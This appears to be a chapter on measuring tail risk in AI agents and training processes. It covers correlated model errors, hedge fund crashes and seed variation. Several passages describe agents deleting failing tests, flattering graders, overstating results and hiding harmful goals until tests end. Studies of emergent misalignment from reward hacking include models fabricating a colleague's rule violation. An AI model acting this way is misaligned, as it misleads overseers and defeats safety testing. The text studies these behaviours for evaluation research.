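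### Choosing a chain of agents by its worst runs

Sometimes a developer can choose which agents to combine. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* represents the options as a graph in which each point is a stage of a task, each arrow is an agent that takes the task from one stage to the next, and each path from start to finish is a possible chain of agents. In one example, a drone can reach its destination through either of two rooms, with a different pair of agents for each route.

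The loss for a chain is the largest loss at any of its steps. This makes sense when only the worst moment matters, such as the drone's closest approach to an obstacle. The aim is to find the path with the lowest value at risk (VaR) or expected shortfall.

Testing every path soon becomes impractical, since 20 successive choices between two agents give over a million paths. The BucketedVaR algorithm avoids this by dividing a risk budget among the steps. For a 90% VaR, the budget is 10%. Suppose the first agent's loss exceeds 5 in 4% of runs and the second agent's in 6%. The chance that at least one loss exceeds 5 is at most 4% + 6% = 10%, so the chain's 90% VaR is at most 5. Splitting the budget evenly might give a looser bound. If the first agent's loss exceeds 4 in 5% of runs and the second agent's exceeds 7 in 5%, the bound is 7.

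The algorithm searches for the best path and the best split together:

1. Divide the budget into equal parts, for example 100 parts of 0.1% each.
2. At each stage, and for each amount of budget used so far, store the best path found and a sample of the results it produces.
3. Run each possible next agent on the stored results, and calculate its VaR for every amount of budget it could use.
4. Keep the extension that gives the lowest bound, and continue to the final stage.

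Averaging the bounds for smaller budgets then gives an approximate expected shortfall.

The sum 4% + 6% is a valid bound no matter how the two losses are related. If two events each have a 10% probability, the chance that at least one happens is between 10% and 20%, and the chance that both happen is between 0% and 10%. Separate measurements are therefore much more informative about whether any step goes wrong than about whether two particular things happen together.

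The researchers tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks: a drone, a maze of 16 rooms, a robot arm, and a player carrying boxes. The algorithm chose the same path as an exhaustive search in all four. In the box task, it estimated a 90% VaR of 176 time steps, compared with 175 from the exhaustive search. In new runs, 90.9% of losses were at or below its estimate. The estimates also stayed accurate in simulated chains of up to 40 agents with independent losses.

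The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula guarantees only that the estimated 90% VaR for the maze is at or above roughly the 51st percentile of the true losses. Reducing that 39-point gap to one percentage point would take about 15 million samples.

Under a second theorem, the bound is nearly exact if the losses at different steps are independent. In that case, with unlimited samples, an estimate of the 90% VaR is no higher than the 90.5th percentile for the best path. The paper argues that independence is reasonable because safety usually has little to do with success at the task. This isn't convincing for language models, where one confusing instruction could make every later step riskier. In a simulation with dependent losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to what the paper calls a correlation of 0.5, though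 by its formula the correlation between two steps' losses was then only 0.25. With complete dependence, the estimates failed by being too high, which is safer than being too low. For ten steps with identical losses, the algorithm would report the 99% VaR instead of the 90% VaR.

Taking the largest loss creates a bigger problem for a case like Knight's. If reading private data and sending a message each have a loss of zero, the largest loss is zero, and the algorithm would rate the combination as perfectly safe. The developer can avoid this by making the loss at one step depend on what happened earlier, as in the box task, where the loss counts how long the player has carried a box across more than one agent's turn. To do this for an agent with private data, somebody would have to know in advance that a later message could be harmful. All four tasks also used small agents trained for movement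 and control, so the results are weak evidence about chains of language models.

### Testing the steps that affect the worst runs

Running a chosen workflow from start to finish can be a wasteful way to measure its worst results, because most runs repeat steps that rarely cause trouble. A developer who can restart the workflow from any step can test some steps more than others. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a fixed number of model calls among the steps in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*. They estimate the average score in the worst 10% of runs, which is expected shortfall with the sign reversed because higher scores are better.

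Suppose a workflow sends each task to one of ten steps at random. Step A scores 0 in 10% of cases and 5/9 in the rest. Each of the other nine steps scores 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten steps have a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/6, and the workflow uses them equally often. Overall, 1% of runs score 0 and 45% score 1/3, so the average in the worst 10% is

(0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 1/3) / 0.1 = 0.3.

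Only A's failure rate affects this figure. Testing the other steps shows more precisely how often they score 1/3 instead of 2/3, but scores of 1/3 already more than fill the worst 10%. Putting essentially all the tests into A reduces the expected squared error to a tenth of what an equal split would give.

In general, let σ be the standard deviation of the effect that one test of a step has on the final estimate. The best share of tests for each step is its σ divided by the sum of σ over all the steps. Each σ is unknown at first, so Tail-Influence Sampling starts with a pilot that tests every step equally. It uses the pilot to estimate each σ, divides most of the remaining tests in proportion to these estimates, and spreads the rest evenly in case the estimates are wrong.

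The pilot can miss a rare failure in a step, and the method then gives that step very few further tests, although it may be the one that matters most. An "anchored" version reduces this risk by averaging the calculated shares of tests with shares based on how often the workflow uses each step.

Bourigault and colleagues tested both versions on workflows in which a language model answers a multiple-choice question and then reviews its answer. Each review prompt contained the question, the current answer, the model's stated confidence and an instruction, but no earlier history. Ten possible answers and nine confidence levels, plus the starting prompt, gave 91 prompts per question. The tests covered 50 questions and six models, and used stored distributions of model responses.

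In workflows of six calls, the plain version's squared error was 38% and 77% larger than that of equal testing for two of the six models. The anchored version had 6% to 9% of the squared error of equal testing for all six. The simpler method of testing steps in proportion to their use also did well. In Phi-4-mini's six-call reviews of financial calculations, the anchored version had 29% to 64% of the squared error of testing complete runs at the same cost.

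### When testing for the mean works as well

A method designed to estimate the mean might do as well, so these gains don't show that the worst runs need a special method. To test this, Bourigault and colleagues compared the anchored version with an otherwise identical method that uses each step's effect on the mean. The table shows how many settings had a difference too large to be chance.

| Workflow | Tail method better | Mean method better |
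|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, ordinary scoring | 11 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Multiple choice, heavy penalty for confident errors | 23 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Review of financial calculations | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Failures were rarer in the financial reviews. A proof in the paper shows that if fewer than 10% of runs fall short of a perfect score, the average of the worst 10% adds no information to the mean, as with the expected shortfall of rare losses in the section on bank capital. The same tests are then best for both measures, and the mean is easier to use because the tester doesn't have to estimate where the worst 10% begins.

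A tester can use the pilot to choose between the methods by calculating how differently they would distribute the remaining tests. Bourigault and colleagues recommend the tail method when at least 21% of the tests would go to different steps. This rule picked the better method, or one of two that tied, in 141 of 148 settings. For an agent that fails in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester interested in the worst 5% should usually test for the mean.

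The method is harder to apply to an agent with tools. The review workflows had 91 possible prompts per question, and each prompt contained everything that could affect the next answer. An agent's next action can depend on its files, its messages and everything it has done, so the same situation may never occur twice. The tester would have to group similar situations, and a careless grouping brings back the problem of separate tests. If one group contains both runs that have read private data and runs that haven't, the calculation will assign the same consequences to an outside message in both.

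## The hedge fund losses of August 2007: many copies acting alike

Knight's loss came from a combination of changes inside one firm. Several firms can also lose money at the same time, even if each firm's software works, because their strategies are too similar. This happened in the week of 6 August 2007 to hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares. They bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. The heavy losses began on 7 and 8 August, although the S&P 500 rose on both days. By the following week, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far.

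### A stand-in for secret strategies

Hedge funds don't publish their strategies, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple one. (This is the same Lo who invented Capital Decimation Partners.) Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The position in share i is

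−(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N,

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day and Rₘ is the average return of all N shares. The positions add up to zero, and the strategy makes money when shares that have moved away from the average move back.

The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into similar trades. Funds made up for this by borrowing more, so Khandani and Lo also calculated the returns at 8:1 leverage, with $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short for each dollar of capital.

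| August 2007 | Tuesday 7 | Wednesday 8 | Thursday 9 | Friday 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 bought and $1 sold short | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| 8:1 leverage | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

The unleveraged loss over the first three days was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 volatility. The leveraged version lost a quarter of its capital. The strategy recovered most of the loss on Friday, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed part of the gain.

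### Selling that caused more selling

Khandani and Lo think a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to raise cash quickly, possibly because of losses on mortgage-related investments. It sold the shares it owned, which pushed their prices down, and bought back the shares it had bet against, which pushed their prices up. Every fund with similar positions lost money. Some of those funds then reduced their positions by making the same trades, which caused further losses. The rebound on Friday fits this account, because prices tend to recover when forced selling stops.

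The losses could have happened even if nothing was wrong with the strategies. Khandani and Lo imagine a fund that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. If several large funds copied it and one had to close its positions quickly, all of them would lose money.

A follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008), also titled *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, used records of individual trades. It found signs that the selling had begun in July and that market-makers, the traders who normally buy when others want to sell, began withdrawing money on 8 August. Both papers rely on simulated portfolios and describe their evidence as indirect because no fund disclosed its trades, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

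A fund that calculated value at risk from past prices would have missed the danger. Its risk depended on how many other funds held the same positions and how much they had borrowed, and neither figure was in its own records. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused a crisis at other kinds of hedge funds, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress.

### One failure a day, or a thousand at once

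Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent. In one case, each copy has a 0.001 daily chance of failing, independently of the others. In the other, a shared trigger, such as a faulty update, has a 0.001 daily chance of occurring and makes every copy fail.

| Failures in one day | Independent copies | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 32 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
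| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 3.9 | 40 |
| Average in the worst 0.1% of days | 5.7 | 1,000 |

A test of one copy would find a failure rate of 0.001 in both fleets. The fleets differ only in the correlation between two copies' failures, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. With n copies, a failure probability of p and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the number of failures is

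np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent. A tester could easily overlook a correlation that small.

The 1,000 failures may also do more than 1,000 times the damage of one. A company's staff can repair one broken database while the others keep working, but they may be unable to repair all of them at the same time.

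### How often different models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its flaws. A company that uses models from different developers may still have joint failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this in two existing sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models answering 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models answering 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

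Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. But agreement was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models, which the plausibility of some wrong answers doesn't obviously explain on its own.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs for job openings. They simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared errors don't account for all of the difference.

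Later studies measured how often models are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product labels. All three studies convert the average correlation ρ between n judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

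| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

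Correlations between pairs can still understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose each of three models fails half the time, and the failures of any two are independent, so the correlation between every pair is zero. If all three are independent, they fail together one time in eight. If the third fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, the three never fail together. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both succeed, all three fail together one time in four.

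Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Chen compares this to a known weakness in models for pricing securities backed by many loans, where the correlation that fits ordinary losses is too low for extreme ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for part of it.

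The correlation also depends on the task and on how a study defines an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On 62 other tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 within a group of weaker performers.

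### When one model checks another

Developers often use one model to check another's work, as several of the tests in earlier sections did. If the first model is wrong with probability p₁ and the checker with probability p₂, the chance that both are wrong on the same yes-or-no question is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If a model is wrong 5% of the time and the model checking it is wrong 10% of the time, both would be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 2.5%, so the checker would miss half of the first model's errors.

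The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When one was wrong, a second would therefore be wrong about 60% of the time. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open model reduced the correlation between their errors to 0.07, but the small models made many more mistakes. A majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 judges.

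In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested whether a checker from a different model family helps. They trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activations of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checker's accuracy matters at least as much as which family it comes from.

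Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

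A second model can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, although Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge. But it is a mistake to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

### From Val and Flo to simulated markets

Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applied the lesson of past market crises to AI traders in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined two trading agents built on deep neural networks. The first, Val, estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs. If Val does well, investors move money to it and similar agents. Hall expects the best designs to converge, which would make prices more accurate in normal times but leave the market with fewer traders who respond differently to a shock. The second agent, Flo, predicts what other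 traders will do. It might learn that unstable markets are profitable and trade in ways that make a shock worse.

Hall called this a thought experiment, said he wasn't seeing it in markets at the time, and accepted that AI traders might turn out as diverse as human ones. AI trading has since become more common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a report by the broker Robinhood of more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026.

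Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Averaging the trades of any number of such models would leave about half of one model's variance. The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance tests suggest, because the 21 pairs of models all come from the same seven.

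The evidence on market effects comes from simulations. Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with copies of one language model, which brought prices closer to the asset's true value. They then gave every copy the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily they followed instructions.

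Wang and Saxena simulated a crash like the one that briefly hit American shares in 2010. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the simulated crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Fixed loss limits outside the model, like the automatic limits that Knight lacked, removed this effect. The size of the crash depends on the simulated market's design.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that when a fleet of agents shares one underlying model, the expected shortfall per agent has a floor that adding more agents can't lower. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the floor. The paper is theoretical and its numbers are only illustrative, so it doesn't show how high the floor is for any real fleet.

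No study in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) measured herding among AI agents in live markets. The laboratory evidence is mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models followed the crowd less than people did, but another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when shown them.

### What a test of the whole population would vary

Suppose a tester runs all 1,000 copies under one day's conditions and sees no failures. If the copies fail independently, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If they share a trigger, the test amounts to one trial, and the upper bound is 95%. To bound the trigger's probability at 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 different sets of conditions without a failure, however many copies run under each.

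Two copies per condition are enough to detect a shared trigger, because when one copy fails, the tester can check whether the other did too. The pair must share whatever real copies share, such as the news, the tools, the software version and the instructions. To find out which of these links the failures, the tester can change one of them for only one copy. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that such details can link errors. One model's errors on different questions had no detectable link when it drew each answer independently, but they had one when a whole pass through the test shared a random seed or the same worked examples.

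In August 2007, each fund's trades changed the prices that the others faced. Testing pairs would not have revealed that danger. To find such a failure, the tester has to run many agents in one simulated environment where they can affect each other. The tester would vary the number of agents, the mix of models and the size of the initial shock, and record the total loss each time. Hall recommended testing trading agents together in this way.

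No hedge fund could have run a realistic version of this test in 2007, because none knew what the others held. An AI developer is better placed, since it can count the copies of its model running on its own servers and simulate the same number. It would still have to guess how many of its competitors' agents those copies would meet.

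## Testing a training process for the range of goals it can produce

Copies of one model also share whatever goal their training produced. A goal here means a disposition that explains an agent's choices across many situations. An agent might delete a failing test in one task, flatter a grader in another and overstate its results in a third. A disposition to get high scores by any available means would explain all three choices, whether or not the agent has anything like a human desire.

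Researchers disagree about whether current models have stable goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) concludes that language models form coherent value systems, which get stronger in larger models. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and Perszyk let five models choose which goals to pursue. People doing the same task explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models settled on a single solution or did poorly, and instances of the same model varied little.

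Even a capable agent can do things that its apparent goal doesn't explain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded at fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a target. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key, which it no longer needed, in 17% of its attempts.

### What a 5% chance of a harmful goal could mean

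A statement that an agent has "a 5% chance of a harmful goal" could describe several different things:

| Meaning of the 5% | What 1,000 copies of one model would do | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The tester is unsure which goal this model has | All have the harmful goal, or none do | Situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions |
| One training run in 20 produces the goal | All have it, or none do | Repeating the training |
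| 5% of prompts bring out the behaviour | All misbehave on the same prompts | More varied prompts |
| Any prompt brings it out in 5% of samples | About 50 misbehave on each prompt | More samples per prompt |

Studying an agent can remove a tester's uncertainty about its goals without changing the agent. Variation between training runs is a property of the training, so further study can only measure it more precisely. Without that measurement, a developer has to guess at a starting estimate of the chance that a new model has a harmful goal. If the developer knows that one training run in 20 produces such a goal, 5% is a sensible starting estimate for a new model from the same process.

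### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the variation within a single trained model. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

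A simple case shows how the measure works. Give a wrong answer a score of 1 and a right one a score of 0, and suppose the model is wrong with probability p. Its average score is p, so bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to p, and the error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that is always wrong on a question has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that is wrong half the time has 0.5. (The main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version gave similar ones.)

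The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. When asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample.

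The clearest result was that errors were less consistent on every type of task when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance.

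Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. An agent can seldom use this method, because it can't average actions such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A forum post, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. Because the measure is only a proportion, a model that almost never errs can have a very high error-incoherence. The post also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most of the experiments, and that none of them justifies conclusions about superintelligent systems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the result on length could have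 a different explanation, since a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it.

In replies to the first post, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another revised the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, arguing that measured trends predict how future systems will behave better than thought experiments do. This researcher thought a model that schemed towards a hidden aim would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce the wrong outcome.

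The last argument fails for a model that schemes only when it has a good opportunity. Suppose an agent pursues a harmful goal in one run in 1,000, but does so competently for 200 steps. By the formula above, its error-incoherence for that behaviour is 0.999, even though all its actions in that run serve one purpose. If it behaves well throughout the test, it makes no errors, so the goal affects neither bias nor variance. The study is good evidence that models' mistakes are less predictable on long tasks. It doesn't measure which goals training can produce, because the researchers didn't retrain the models they sampled.

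### What 10,000 clean tests show about a goal

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful goal and a 95% chance that it has a harmless one. A model with the harmless goal passes every test. A model with the harmful goal fails each test with probability q, independently of the others. After n tests with no failures, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the harmful goal as

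0.05(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.05(1 − q)ⁿ + 0.95].

For 10,000 clean tests, the answer depends almost entirely on q:

| How often the harmful goal would show in a test | Chance that such a model passes all 10,000 | Probability of the harmful goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 5% |
| 1 test in 100,000 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 1 test in 10,000 | 37% | 1.9% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 0.005% | About 2 in a million |

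If the harmful goal produces exactly the same behaviour as the harmless one in every test, the tests provide no evidence of which goal the model has. By the rule of three, they still show that the model fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases under test conditions. But an agent might behave well on small tasks and act on its harmful goal only when it controls a large account.

A tester usually doesn't know q. Suppose half of the original 5% belongs to a harmful goal that would show in 1 test in 1,000, and half to one that would never show. After 10,000 clean tests, the detectable goal is practically ruled out, and the probability of the hidden one is 0.025/0.975, or about 2.6%. A million more tests of the same kind would not lower that probability. To reduce it further, the tester needs a situation in which the hidden goal would lead to different behaviour, or better evidence about how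 often the training produces such goals.

### Kalai's proposal to test the process

Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to get both kinds of evidence in an April 2025 talk. Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, suggests testing the program that trains a model, not the finished model. The method would work as follows:

1. Create many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and simulated inhabitants.
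2. Run the same training program in each world, which produces a different model each time.
3. Let each model act in its world for long enough to see the consequences.
4. Use another program to decide whether the result was a failure. The criterion could be unfair treatment, loss of human control or the death of everyone in the simulation.

A tester can give a model great power in a simulated world and let events continue to the end, which nobody could safely do in the real world. This could reveal a goal that stayed hidden during ordinary tests.

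The bound comes from counting each world as one trial, even though each model is tested thousands of times within its world. If the training process produces no failures in 300 independently chosen worlds, the rule of three gives a failure rate below about 1% for worlds chosen the same way, at 95% confidence. Each world can have its own random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, so the result accounts for random variation in training as well as differences between worlds.

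The bound applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from the same collection as the simulations. Kalai identifies this as the central difficulty and recommends a broad range of simulations, because a single one could be wrong in a way that matters. But a broader range can weaken the bound for realistic worlds. If the failure rate across all simulated worlds is at most ε, and a share w of those worlds resemble the real one in the ways that matter, the failure rate in the realistic worlds could be as high as ε/w. With a 1% bound overall, it could be 10% if a tenth of the worlds are realistic, and 100% if only one in a hundred is. If none is realistic, the simulations give no bound for the real world.

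The training process also has to be the same in simulation as in reality. Current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody can generate 300 invented civilisations with equally rich records. A smaller model trained on simpler data might never become capable enough to pursue the goal that worries the tester. The failure criterion can also be flawed, for example by missing a gradual loss of control that the simulated inhabitants never notice.

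A developer could also invalidate the guarantee by adjusting the training program until it passes in a fixed set of worlds, so Kalai's method would need new worlds, and a new model for each, after every change to the program. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) reports a related problem in agents that learned by trial and error in a few environments. Some behaved perfectly there but failed dangerously in new environments drawn from the same distribution.

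Kalai describes the proposal as expensive and says that it has no paper yet, although it draws loosely on work from 2021. Running 300 complete training runs is not feasible for a frontier model. The idea is more practical for the last stage of training, where a developer can repeat a short process many times from an existing model.

### Training the same model again with a different seed

Small experiments of this kind already exist, though without the simulated worlds. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used training examples that fit two rules, one based on counting symbols and the other on how they nest. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the random seed and the training settings affected which rule the network applied to new examples. An older type of network consistently learned the nesting rule. The same training data can therefore lead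 to different rules, and the design of the network can make one rule much more likely than another.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how the random seed affects safety. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on ordinary instructions with no harmful content, repeated each procedure with five seeds, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. All the fine-tuned models complied more often than the originals, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, the same procedure produced models that complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

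Other experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did the same with Llama 3.3 70B. Both teams used a test in which the model is an assistant at a trading firm. It will get a larger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could fabricate a violation.

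In some conditions, the models first read thousands of invented documents about cheating. The table shows how much the results differed between runs that used the same procedure:

| Experiment | Training runs | Range between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues: unsafe requests fulfilled, most extreme case | 5 | 73% to 82% |
| Golechha and colleagues: framing a colleague, Olmo 7B after documents | 2 | 39% to 65% |
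| Golechha and colleagues: the same, with hints about cheating as well | 2 | 44% to 71% |
| Jose and Stastny: misalignment score, hints only | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Jose and Stastny: misalignment score after documents | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B only twice per condition, which is too few runs to tell whether the hints made the model frame colleagues more often. The rate averaged 57.5% with hints and 52% without, a difference of 5.5 points, while runs with identical training differed by 26 or 27 points. A researcher who trained one model per condition could have found that the hints raised the rate by 32 points or lowered it by 21.

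Jose and Stastny had enough runs for a clearer answer. Their documents presented cheating as acceptable and were meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways. All four models trained on the documents scored worse than all five trained without them. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents had no effect, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8%. Treating thousands of test answers as independent evidence would have exaggerated the precision.

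The result also shows how a test of the process can reveal what a test of the model misses. Before the training on coding tasks, the models given the documents gave answers that favoured cheating and defended that view when challenged, so by those tests the documents had worked. Only the next stage of training showed that the documents had made the final models worse.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the cut-off for statistical significance. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, lost 0.99 points of alignment on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger loss counted as misalignment.

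The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, after a model has learned its task but before it becomes misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because that was safe in the first would have released a misaligned model, so each new run needs its own tests.

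Not all of these differences reflect different goals. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to play games that reward cooperation. In one game, two of eight seeds ended up earning the same rewards as a player that never cooperates. The paper traces these poor runs to a mismatch that developed between the probabilities used for training and those used to generate the answers. The models' language also deteriorated, so a broken training run explains the results better than a selfish goal does.

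Some evidence also suggests that training outcomes vary less than a lottery's would. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) changed the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad misalignment, and found no strong example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone only with an added penalty, because the general version fits the training data better and is more stable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. However, that study compared predictions of the next piece of text, and two models could agree on nearly all of those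 while differing in a rare, harmful behaviour.

Repeating the training with new seeds also misses variation that comes from the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covered far more data, with 13 datasets and eight models, but used only one seed for each of the 104 combinations.

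Testing a training process on small models is cheaper, but the results may not apply to large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size.

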